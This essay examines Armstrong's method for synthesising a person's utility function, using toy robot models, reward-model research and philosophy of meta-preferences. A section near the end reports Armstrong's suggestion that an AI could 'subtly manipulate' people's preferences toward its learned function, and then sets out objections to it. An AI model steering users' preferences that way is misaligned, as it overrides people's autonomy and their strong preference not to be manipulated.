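The formula doesn't determine where one linked set sits relative to another, because raising the utility of every outcome in a set by the same amount leaves the differences within it unchanged, so the energy stays the same. Armstrong therefore gives every linked set the same average. If someone's only preferences were A over C and B over D, then A and B would both get 1/2, C and D would both get −1/2, and E would get 0.

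This rule causes the odd values on the robot's conveyor belt. The belt has four positions and carries objects to the right and out of the room. The robot dislikes each step to the right, with weight 1. For red cubes, it also prefers the floor to the belt, with weight 2. For eggs, this second weight would be 3 lower, or -1, so Armstrong treats the preference as absent. No remaining preference compares an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else.

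The values of the four belt positions and the world outside must therefore average 0, so an egg is worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 along the belt and −2 once it has left. Armstrong's common-sense values would be 0, −1, −2 and −3 along the belt, and −4 for leaving. Since the floor is worth 0, the robot would rather end its shift with an egg at the start of the belt than on the floor, and the penalty for losing an egg is half what it should be. One of the robot's meta-preferences later removes these values.

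A commenter on *Toy model piece 1* had already raised a more serious version of the problem. Suppose someone thinks that more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and that they would prefer a country with a good safety net if they lived in extreme poverty. No world fits both descriptions, so these preferences produce two separate sets, and on average a good world scores the same as a terrible one.

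Armstrong replied that the AI should add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. He said each partial preference is only a piece of the whole. When a reader of *Toy model piece 5* asked why the averages should be equal, he answered that there was no information to distinguish the sets. He was also thinking of what happens when this function is added to another that does distinguish them.

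His reply works for poverty, because almost everybody has the third preference. But it gives great influence to the preferences that link one set to another. If only one preference links two sets, the AI can always satisfy it exactly, however weak it is, by moving a whole set up or down. Suppose the robot slightly preferred an egg on the floor to one at the start of the belt, with a weight of 0.01. The values on the belt would fall from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to almost exactly the common-sense values. That is an improvement, but a preference a thousand times weaker than the ones about bins would have lowered the value of every egg on the belt by 2, and a mistake about that preference would have moved the values just as far. An AI would therefore need to find many links between two sets before relying on their relative position.

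For people, the unlinked sets could be very large. *Toy model piece 4* distinguishes an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars in which many people exist as computer uploads. Someone might have many preferences about life within each of these but none that compare one with another. Setting the average utility of each set equal would then rate a typical village as highly as a typical interstellar civilisation. Armstrong would rather avoid situations so far from ordinary life, but an AI would still need some idea of how much to value avoiding them.

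The result also depends on how finely the AI divides up the worlds. Another objection to *Toy model piece 1* concerns a person who ranks A < B < C < D and, separately, X < Y < Z. The scoring in that post puts neighbours two points apart and centres each chain on 0, so D gets 3 and Z gets 2. If the second chain also includes two near-copies of X that differ from it by the position of a single atom, and the person likes each copy very slightly less, that chain has five worlds and Z's score rises to 4, above D's.

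Armstrong answered that such weak preferences belong in a separate partial preference with a low weight. This puts the copies very close together, but it doesn't solve the problem when the AI gives linked sets equal averages, because each copy still counts as one outcome. With steps of 1, D is worth 1.5 and Z is worth 1. If the AI distinguishes four near-copies of X, the second set has five worlds at the bottom. The AI then has to raise the whole set to keep its average at 0, which puts Z at about 1.57, again above D. The AI could count near-copies as a single outcome, but somebody would have to decide how similar two worlds must be to count as one, which is another normative assumption.

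### How much disagreement is left over?

Statisticians had worked on a similar problem before Armstrong. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, wanted to rank things like films from ratings by many people, each of whom had seen only a few. For each pair of films, let Y be the average strength of preference for one over the other, and n the number of people who compared them. Their method gives each film a score s that minimises

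Σ n × (Y − (s(H) − s(G)))².

Armstrong's formula for simple preferences is the special case in which n and Y both equal w. The method also fits a single person, because the "voters" can be that person's different criteria. Jiang and colleagues point out that someone who uses several criteria can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Using one number for both purposes can reverse an order that fits every preference. Suppose someone prefers A to B with weight 1, A to C with weight 1, and B to C with weight 4. The order A, B, C fits all three preferences, but the least-energy function gives C a value of 0, A about 2.78 and B about 3.56, so it puts B above A. This happens because the weights imply inconsistent distances. If B is 4 better than C, and A is only 1 better than C, then B should be 3 better than A. This outweighs the person's direct preference for A over B, which has a weight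 of only 1.

Armstrong defends the double use of weights by saying that people with a weak preference both see little difference between the options and don't care much about their order. He accepts that this might not hold for other agents, but there is some evidence that it holds for people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare pairs of AI responses and judge the same pairs again three days later. The study tested its models only on preferences marked "much better" because those marked "slightly better" were too inconsistent.

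But small preferences can also be firm. Someone offered either £100 or £101, with no conditions attached, will take £101 every time, even though the difference is tiny. With separate numbers for size and priority, the AI could record a small preference and still give high priority to getting it right. With one number, it has to either exaggerate the difference or let other preferences easily reverse the order.

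Jiang and colleagues also measure how far a ranking can be trusted. The sum of the squared preferences splits exactly into a part that the scores account for and a remainder that comes entirely from circular preferences. In the five-outcome example, this sum is 5. The least-energy function accounts for 4⅔, leaving 1/3, or about 7%. The remainder is a preference of 1/3 each for A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the robot's red cubes, the remainder is only about 0.6%.

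At the other extreme, someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly. As with the circle of Australian cities, all three then get the same value, and the remainder is 100%. An AI that kept only the function would mistake this person for an indifferent one, although they will object to every choice it makes. The remainder is the energy of the chosen function, so the AI has already calculated it and could keep it as a warning.

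The remainder can also indicate where a ranking is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues separate inconsistency in triangles, which are cycles of three options, from inconsistency in longer loops that contain no triangles. If nearly all the inconsistency is in the triangles, it probably affects only options of similar value. In their example, gourmets disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. An AI could apply the same reasoning to one person, acting on their broad preferences and asking them about choices between options of similar value.

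### What do reward models lose?

Companies that develop language models already turn conflicting judgements into numbers on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that at best this compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single number.

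Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, it assumes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

The Bradley-Terry model is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and two options, so if one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, people choose it about 73% of the time. Fitting the model therefore estimates how much better a response is from how often people choose it. This is the model's biggest difference from Armstrong's method, which needs a direct estimate of preference strength. For the person who always takes £101, the model would make the gap in reward between £100 and £101 unlimited.

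The methods are otherwise similar. The logarithm of the odds that people choose one option over another can serve as Y in the formula of Jiang and colleagues. Like Armstrong's function, a Bradley-Terry reward gives each option one number, so it cannot represent circular preferences.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. The log-odds are log 2 for each comparison, so they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle. Differences in reward around a cycle always add up to 0, so no reward function can match all three log-odds. The best-fitting reward function gives all three responses the same value and predicts 50% for each comparison.

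Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's avoidable error has exactly two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from disagreements that no single scale can fit. A model that describes responses in more detail reduces the first part but may increase the second, because it can detect more of the circles. In the example, a model that could not distinguish the first response from the third would not detect the circle, but its best prediction would still be 50% for every pair, so it would do no better. In experiments with three sets of real preferences, including ones about sushi and jokes, the total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail.

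These results concern judgements pooled from many people, but the arithmetic is the same for judgements from one person's different mental models. A more detailed description of a person's options may therefore reveal more conflict and make U_H fit their judgements less well. The poorer fit would not be a reason to prefer the less detailed description, since the conflict exists either way.

These circles matter in practice only if they are more than noise. Someone who ranks three things consistently but sometimes makes mistakes will occasionally produce a circle by accident, and averaging many answers would remove it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether such mistakes explain the inconsistencies in language models' choices, and rejects this for nearly every combination of model and data set. The inconsistencies were too structured to be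 random variation around one ranking. The title suggests that several rankings work better than one, which resembles Armstrong's picture of a person with many partial models. The experiment did not involve people, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives a reason to expect something similar in them. Different attributes can dominate different comparisons, so someone choosing a flat might decide between two by price, another two by location, and the last two by size.

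A model can keep the circular part instead of discarding it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the preference for one response over another as a difference in reward plus a separate term that can represent circular preferences. With a small language model, Gemma-2B, this approach raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%. The modest gain suggests that a single scale captures most of what that test measures.

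Keeping the circular part also makes it harder to say what the AI should do, because there may be no best option. Huang and colleagues train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing responses that no alternative beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time. An assistant that followed someone's circular preferences in this way would pick among the three options at random. A function that values the options equally would also allow this, so in this simplest case the circular part adds only the information that the person is conflicted.

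### Reward models for one person

Some of the disagreement in RLHF arises because developers pool the judgements of people who want different things. Researchers have tried to avoid this by fitting a separate reward model to each user. This is the closest current practice comes to constructing U_H from data.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to that user alone. They tested this on two large collections of judgements about AI responses, PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, they studied 200 people who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. A standard reward model correctly predicted 64% of the comparisons held back for testing, and theirs predicted 67%. But all the improvement came from the shared part. Removing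 the individual parts changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and those parts helped no more for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

LoRe, an existing method for personalising reward models, did worse than the standard model. It reproduced 99.5% of the comparisons it had learned from but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its data. A function that fits nearly everything someone has said may therefore predict poorly what they will say next. When Eldagla and colleagues adjusted their own model to new users with five comparisons each, its predictions were 1.2 percentage points worse than with the shared reward.

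To check that their method could detect individual preferences, they created artificial users with strong and often opposite tastes. For these users, a reward fitted to the right user was 40 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to someone else. On the two real data sets, the difference was about zero. When they inserted an artificial preference into the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. There was therefore enough data to detect a strong preference of that kind, but the method could still have missed weaker preferences or ones that take another form.

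Other personalised models have the same weakness. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) replaced each user's settings in several such models with those learned for a different user. This barely changed which texts the models selected. A word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1 changed by at most 0.0008.

Individual preferences do exist, but reward models often fail to recognise them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify which response suits a particular user. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, although nearly perfect accuracy was possible. These data also cover only preferences about chatbot responses, which may differ less between people than preferences about how to live.

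Preferences may conflict partly because the judgements themselves are unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people in PRISM who rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The paper classifies 44 such inconsistencies. It concludes that the person had no real attitude in 25 cases and constructed a preference when asked in 14. Only one case seemed to involve a real preference that had not yet settled. Because the paper classifies only cases where the ratings differed, these counts do not show how common the problem is.

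Armstrong's formula would average such ratings, so 87 and 54 would become 70.5, which looks like a moderately favourable opinion. This is a sensible estimate if the person was expressing a real opinion with some random error, but if they had no opinion, the average wrongly implies that they did. The spread of the answers helps to distinguish these cases, so an AI would need to record it along with the average. Armstrong's robot has a spread for each of its weights, but the basic formula ignores it.

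A reward model also gets much less information than Armstrong's procedure would, because its training data show only which of two responses someone chose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that when people have different preferences, no finite number of these paired choices is enough to identify the underlying preferences and how common each is, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The same difficulty would arise for one person who judged by price on some occasions and by location on others. Armstrong's AI would not have to infer which mental model produced each judgement or how strongly the person felt, because it would already have that information.

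## What do preferences about one's own preferences change?

People have views on what they want as well as wants. Someone might think any of the following about their weight:

- I want to be thin.
- I want to be fat.
- I don't want to care about my weight.

The wish not to want to be thin is a meta-preference. Like the wish to be fat, it counts against the wish to be thin, but getting fatter would not satisfy it. An assistant that confused the two would try to make a person fatter when they only wanted to stop worrying about their weight.

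### Endorsing and rejecting

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* distinguishes these attitudes by giving each value v a weight and a set of endorsements. The weight w(v), from 0 to 100, measures how strongly the person accepts the value. The endorsement θ(v, x), from −1 to 1, measures how strongly v supports or rejects a reward or another value x. Let S be a reward for being slim, so −S rewards the opposite. The value "I want to be thin" endorses S, "I want to be fat" endorses −S, and "I don't want to care" rejects both.

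The AI then multiplies each reward R by

max(0, Σ w(v) × θ(v, R))

and adds up the results. Because the multiplier cannot fall below zero, rejecting a reward can remove it but never reverse it.

Suppose the wish to be thin has a weight of 40. If the person also wants to be fat with a weight of 60, the total is 40S − 60S = −20S, and the AI should help them get fatter. If they instead wish, with a weight of 60, not to care about their body size, the weight on S is max(0, 40 − 60) = 0 and the weight on −S is max(0, −60) = 0, so the AI ignores their body size. If the wish not to care has a weight of only 10, the weight on S is 30.

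A person can reject one value because of another in the same way. For example, "all human enhancements are fine" is a reason to reject a wish to avoid liposuction, and "short-term values are less important" is a reason to reject the wish for bacon.

This becomes difficult when values refer to each other. Suppose two values of weight 5 fully endorse each other, and the AI repeatedly adds each one's latest weight to the other's original weight. Both weights go from 5 to 10, then 15, and keep growing without limit. If the two values reject each other, both weights drop to 0. That removes the objections, so the weights return to 5, then drop to 0 again.

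Armstrong's solution is to put all the values in some order σ and go through them once:

W_σ(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ W_σ(u) × θ(u, v)),

where the sum covers only the values u that come before v. The AI does this for every possible order and averages the results. When the two values endorse each other, the earlier one gets 5 and the later one 10, so both average 7.5. When they reject each other, the earlier one gets 5 and the later one 0, so both average 2.5.

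Averaging over the orders always gives an answer, but it weakens meta-preferences that are not part of a loop. If a person has a desire of weight 5 and a wish of weight 5 not to have that desire, and the desire does not concern the wish, one would expect the desire to disappear. But the wish comes first in only half the orders, so the desire keeps an average weight of 2.5. Armstrong told readers who disliked maths to skip this part because it contained "no real insight".

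A commenter suggested sorting values into levels, where the values in each level apply only to those in the level below, and seeing what happens as more levels are added. This would give the wish its full effect. If two values count against each other, the answer would alternate between 5 and 0 with each added level, which the commenter thought might be a way to handle contradictions. The alternation would at least show that there is a contradiction, whereas an average of 2.5 looks like an ordinary weak preference.

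### The robot's opinion of its own preferences

In 2019, Armstrong avoided most loops by requiring each meta-preference to refer only to preferences below it. The AI combines the meta-preferences first, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Meta-preferences affect outcomes only through these weights.

The sorting robot's preferences had weights of 20, 12 and 12 for red cubes and 17, 9 and 9 for blue eggs, where the first weight in each set is for the comparison between the two bins. *Full toy model for preference learning* also gives the robot two meta-preferences. It wants its preferences about cubes and eggs to be symmetrical, with weight 1, and only preferences involving the bins to matter, with weight 2.

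The wish for symmetry moves each weight by 1 towards its counterpart, giving 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs. A weight of 1.5 would have made them equal. The AI then applies the energy-minimising formula again. If a is the weight for one bin over the other and b is the weight for each comparison with the floor, the formula makes the right bin worth

x = (a² + b²) / (2a + b).

This is 482/49, or about 9.84, for a cube, and 424/46, or about 9.22, for an egg.

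The wish about bins removes all the values on the conveyor belt, including the odd positive values for eggs. Those values came from just two preferences, of weights 2 and 1, and the wish reduces both weights to zero. This is how a wish with a weight of only 2 can remove the loss of 4.44 that the robot had when a cube left on the belt.

The robot dropped the penalty for letting objects leave on the belt because it wanted tidier values. That penalty was also its only reason to press the button that kept strange objects out of the room, so the robot lost a useful form of caution it had never considered.

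The rule also means that a weak meta-preference can remove many preferences, because it acts at full strength on each one it opposes. Suppose someone enjoys their friends' company in ten different ways, each with weight 1, and has a wish of weight 2 to be more self-sufficient. If the AI records ten separate preferences, the wish eliminates all of them. If it records a single preference of weight 10, a weight of 8 remains. Whether any preference for friends' company remains can therefore depend on how finely the AI divides up the person's preferences.

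### Should higher-order preferences win?

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about preferences central to his account of what a person is. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds serious problems in the essay but credits it with widespread influence on ethics and the philosophy of mind. Frankfurt was interested in "second-order volitions", in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. As Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, he held that every person has them. He called a creature without any a "wanton", because it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

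One of his examples is an addict who takes a drug but wants his desire to abstain to prevail. According to a summary from Pomona College, this addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

Armstrong's procedure would work on a wanton without changes, since it has defaults for everything a wanton has no opinion about. The addict is more of a problem. If the craving has a weight of 10 and the wish to be rid of it a weight of 3, the craving keeps a weight of 7, and the AI has a considerable reason to supply the drug. Concern for health or family might outweigh this, but the addict's rejection of the craving would not settle the matter, although Frankfurt's account suggests it should.

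Armstrong argues that higher-order preferences should not automatically override other preferences. For example, he argues that a vague desire to meet some formal standard should not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. Higher-order desires are also not always wiser. Someone raised to be ashamed of being gay might sincerely wish to lose their same-sex desires, and it is far from obvious that an AI should give that wish priority.

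His definition of weight may also help with the case of the addict, because the strength of a judgement need not match how hard the desire is to resist. By that definition, an addict who imagines taking the drug and judges it only slightly better than abstaining has a weak preference for it, however often they give in.

June Ku gives higher-order preferences much more authority. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, presents computer code for deriving an ethical goal for AI from human brains, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. For each brain, the procedure outlined in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* works roughly as follows:

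1. The AI finds the decision algorithm that the brain implements. Running the brain and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the algorithms that match, the AI favours one that describes the brain compactly, explains as much as possible, and makes the person coherent and rational.
2. The algorithm includes a higher-order utility function, which scores decisions about what to value and how to decide.
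3. The AI simulates all the ways the person might continue from their present state. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if the person's decisions about what to value satisfy their higher-order standards, and if little else has changed their values.
4. The AI combines the utility functions of these continuations with a social welfare function, the kind of rule economists use to merge the preferences of many people.

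If the bacon eater's own standards tell them to drop goals that make them miserable, a continuation in which they reason their way out of wanting to be slim counts for much more than one in which an advertisement changes their mind. A commenter asked how Ku could tell distortions, like the advertisement's effect, from legitimate changes, since what is a bias for one person may be a taste for another. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards.

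Replying to a comment on the 2021 post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku wrote that our conscious desires "don't matter that much" unless the standards we use in reflection endorse them. Armstrong instead lets an ordinary preference keep its weight unless something opposes it. They differ partly because Ku wants an AI to do better at ethics than any human has, while Armstrong wants to summarise what one person prefers.

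Ku's approach deals with the unwilling addict more convincingly, but it relies heavily on finding the right algorithm in the first step. The preference for algorithms that make people rational is a normative assumption, and a mistake in that first step would attribute the wrong standards to the person in every later step. Ku has no way to check the whole procedure on a real brain. About 42% of the code's functions had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because a program written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

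### Preferences about the procedure

Some meta-preferences concern how the AI should combine preferences. Armstrong supposes that the robot would like the AI to put less trust in weights that come from more variable answers. To do this, the AI would subtract from each weight its standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. If the standard deviation is 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for the comparisons with the floor, the weights fall to 18, 9 and 9 for cubes and 17, 8 and 8 for eggs. The formula then gives 9 and 8.40, the values Armstrong reports.

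| | Cube in right bin | Egg in right bin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preferences | 10.46 | 8.60 | 1.22 |
| Symmetry, and only bins matter | 9.84 | 9.22 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain weights discounted too | 9.00 | 8.40 | 1.07 |

The discount lowers both values by about 9%, so it hardly affects how the robot trades off cubes against eggs. It would matter more if the robot also cared about something whose weight was certain.

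The AI mixes the functions in the last two rows in the proportion d to w, rather than switching entirely to the method the robot wants. Here d is a default weight for the standard method, and w is the weight of the robot's wish. If d and w are equal, a cube is worth 9.42 and an egg 8.81. Nothing about the robot determines d. If d were very large, anyone's opinion of the procedure would have almost no effect on it, and if d were very small, even a passing thought about method could change it completely.

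The AI needs a standard method, even if the person would like another, because people's views about how to combine preferences also conflict and have to be combined somehow. For example, someone may want a simple moral system and also want to keep all the complicated things they value. Letting such views determine how they themselves are combined would bring back the loops. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could reinforce itself, and "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself.

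Armstrong therefore applies the standard method to the highest level of these meta-preferences, uses the result to decide how to combine the next level, and works downwards. He would let people determine more of the method if somebody found a version that always reached an answer and did not boost some preferences through feedback. He also wants these meta-preferences to be about the process rather than its result, so he would accept "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple".

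Methods that produce a weighted mixture do not suit people who want all or nothing. Some supporters of total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the total wellbeing in them, strongly prefer the pure theory to a mixture that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. Such a mixture will nearly always disappoint them. Armstrong listed this as an unsolved problem in 2018.

Charlie Steiner doubted that an AI would describe people in the right terms, and he also doubted that this kind of meta-reasoning would improve the result. He wrote in 2019 that people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented, and that if he distrusted an AI, more meta-reasoning would make him trust it less. He accepted that Armstrong's scheme needs meta-reasoning, but only because the scheme gathers many separate judgements without an explicit model of the person to make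 them consistent.

An example in Armstrong's *Preferences over non-rewards* supports Steiner. A religious believer, whose faith is mistaken, wants to keep believing and avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure that their deity would protect them from doubt if they looked into these arguments. "Do you want to doubt your deity?" and "Do you want to learn the truth?" amount to the same question for this person, but the person would answer them very differently. If the AI gave great weight to either answer, it could transform the person's other values because of how a question was worded.

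Armstrong shared some of this concern. He warned in 2018 that giving more weight to philosophical consistency would make the result more elegant but more likely to lose key parts of human values. He also doubted that many people have strong intuitions about the right method, and suspected that those who do mostly want to favour a particular value. This suggests that most people would leave the defaults alone, which limits the damage, but also that the remaining opinions are poor evidence about method. Steiner's criticism therefore seems strong for preferences about the procedure, and is a reason to make d large. It is weaker for a wish to stop caring about one's weight, which is easier to understand and has more predictable effects.

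*Relative exchange rate between preferences* suggests using meta-preferences more modestly, to limit how much of one thing the AI may trade for another. The AI would look for a general formula that respects these limits in every situation and smooths out noise in the person's particular judgements. The bacon eater might say, for example, that no amount of bacon is worth ten years of life. People can probably judge a statement like that more reliably than a rule for combining preferences.

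### Identity preferences

Armstrong treats some preferences differently because they concern what kind of person someone is. For example, he wants to understand how black holes work himself, which is separate from wanting somebody to understand them. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books.

If he gave up reading altogether because generosity scored slightly better, he would feel that he had lost part of himself. But when he chooses between reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, he is fine with putting all his effort where it does more good.

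For identity preferences he therefore proposes a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst. If G is the score for generosity and R the score for reading, and both have the same weight, it is

(G × e^−G + R × e^−R) / (e^−G + e^−R).

The lower score gets the larger multiplier. Here are three ways of life, scored by this formula and by adding:

| Generosity | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
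|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |

The two methods rank them in opposite orders, as Armstrong wanted, but the formula has a small fault. If someone never reads, a generosity of 1 scores 0.27, while a generosity of 10 scores almost nothing, so the AI has a slight incentive to make the person less generous. Another smooth version of the minimum, −log(e^−G + e^−R), avoids this because it rises whenever either score rises.

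Either version makes the choice of scale very important. If the AI doubled its scores for reading, the person in the middle row would score 6 on both and come out best. The default could also misrepresent people who want to devote themselves to one thing, such as a chess player who would gladly give up everything else. Armstrong says that the person's own exchange rate between preferences should ultimately decide how the AI combines them, so this player could override the default.

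In the toy model, Armstrong adds another robot that sorts objects in the same room. Asked beforehand, the first robot does not mind which of them does the sorting, but mid-shift it wants to achieve at least as much as the other robot. If U is its own score and U′ is the other's, its utility is approximately the smaller of 2U and U + U′. When the first robot has 20 points and the other has 60, the smaller is 2U = 40, so another point for the first robot adds 2 and another point for the other adds nothing. When the first has 60 and the other has 20, the smaller is U + U′ = 80, so another point for either robot adds 1.

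The AI now has to choose between the robot's impartial answer and its later, competitive one. By default, somebody must decide which to use. But the robot may have a strong meta-preference for following its expected later judgements, while wrongly believing that it will stay impartial. The AI knows that the robot will become competitive, so it uses the competitive answer. Here a meta-preference lets the AI correct a person's mistake about themselves, though the result may surprise them.

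### When people reject the answer

Some preferences are about their own weight, such as a conviction that this very conviction should count for more than anything else. In 2018 Armstrong set every value's endorsement of itself to zero, and in 2019 he left some self-referential preferences out of the synthesis. Otherwise any preference could gain unlimited weight by referring to itself in this way. Someone who sincerely puts their children before everything else can still express this as a wish to give their other preferences less weight, which does not refer to itself.

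Armstrong worried more about people's ordinary tendency to reject preferences that someone else assigns to them. He thinks that if an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", almost all of them would be inclined to answer "no!", even though they might have accepted the same utility function if they had reached it themselves. *Preferences over non-rewards* calls this attitude "You're not the boss of me!" and notes that people resent a situation much more if somebody forced or manipulated them into it.

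In 2018 he was not sure how much of a problem this was. If someone would object equally to every possible function, the objection gives the AI no reason to choose one over another, so the AI can ignore it. If they would object to some more than others, the AI can treat that as one more preference and try to keep the objection small.

A person may also want to agree with the AI's utility function, which can give the AI a reason to change their preferences. Suppose the AI expects the person to end up giving some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and therefore uses 5, as it would under the 2018 scheme. The person will disagree with a weight of 5 either way, so the AI has a reason to push them towards it.

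In 2019 Armstrong suggested that if an AI's designers were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences towards it. He thought that other preferences should prevent the AI from forcibly rewriting people so that they wanted U_H. When a commenter asked why anyone would want this manipulation, he explained that it would compensate for the rebellious impulses that made U_H unstable.

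The commenter replied that the AI should let people have these moments and change their utility function if they think they want to. They might eventually learn that being capricious with the AI did not serve them well. If they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel even more and trust it less.

There is a further objection on Armstrong's own terms. Most people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, so an accurate U_H would include that preference, and an AI maximising U_H would have to count the steering as a loss of utility. The person's rebellious impulse, as Armstrong describes it, is weaker than that preference, so using steering to override it seems to lose more utility than it gains.

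Armstrong also mentions Tim Genewein's gentler suggestion of involving the person in constructing the function. The AI could draft it and then refine it with them. This fits the complaint, since people may object less to the function's content than to having it imposed on them. But the more say a person has while the AI is learning, the more opportunities the AI has to influence what they say, so it would still need some safeguard against steering them.

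## Should the result be a utility function at all?

Someone who helped the AI draft U_H might still object to its form. U_H ranks each possible world above, below or equal to every other, and Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from this. He says he chose a utility function for two practical reasons, not for its elegance.

One reason to use a utility function is stability. An advanced AI may be able to rewrite itself, and Armstrong thinks utility functions survive such rewriting much better than other kinds of preference. An AI that judges a proposed rewrite by its current utility function will normally keep that function, because a successor with different aims would score lower on it. Armstrong also expects human preferences to become stable in the near future. He would rather build a stable summary now than let an unstable one drift until it happened to settle.

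The other reason is that a utility function is portable. A routine for tidying one kitchen may be useless in another, but a function that scores kitchens on tidiness can guide a different robot in a different house. One commenter on the agenda saw a drawback. Suppose designers want a robot that accepts correction, and have a test that scores how a robot makes decisions. Because a utility function scores worlds, they would have to translate the test into scores for worlds, and each translation could introduce errors. The commenter wondered whether stability made this unavoidable.

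### What the axioms require

The best-known argument that a rational agent has a utility function rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns gambles, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists its four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
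- **Continuity.** Preferences change smoothly with probability. If B lies between A and C, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If they prefer A to B, they still do after the same chance of getting C instead is added to both.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Their preferences between gambles also determine how far apart outcomes are in utility. If A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is exactly as good as B, then B has utility 0.7.

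Armstrong bases his distances on the strength of judgements, not on gambles. His sorting robot values a cube in the right bin at 10.46 and an egg in the right bin at 8.60, with the floor at 0. An AI maximising expected utility would therefore give up a guaranteed egg in the right bin for an 83% chance of a cube in the right bin. None of the robot's judgements were about risk, so the theorem doesn't support that choice.

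People seem to break all four axioms. *Beyond Preferences* cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates intransitive preferences with Warren Quinn's example of a man with a pain device that has 1,001 settings. Each week he can turn it up by one, which makes a negligible difference to the pain, and collect $10,000. He prefers each increase to staying where he is, but at the end he would gladly return all $10 million to go back to setting zero.

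The economist Maurice Allais described the standard case against independence. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair is just the first with an 89% chance of £1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options.

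Continuity fails if no amount of money would persuade someone to accept even the tiniest risk of betraying a friend. This is harder to establish, because people who say they would refuse may still take such risks without thinking about them.

### Why almost anything can have a utility function

Someone whose preferences break the axioms can lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less. This supports Armstrong's argument from stability, since an agent that noticed such losses would have a reason to change its preferences.

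But whether the dealer is exploiting her depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include whole histories, a utility function could give higher numbers to histories with more swaps, and she would be getting exactly what she wants. A similar function exists for any behaviour. It gives 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others, much like the reward that made Dan love taking two counters. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that only twitches.

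U_H has to cover whole histories, and almost any behaviour maximises some utility function of that kind. Having a utility function in this sense therefore does not make an agent's goals stable. The twitching creature, for example, never consults its function and would do nothing to protect it. An AI has a reason to protect its goals only if it uses an explicit utility function to judge changes to itself.

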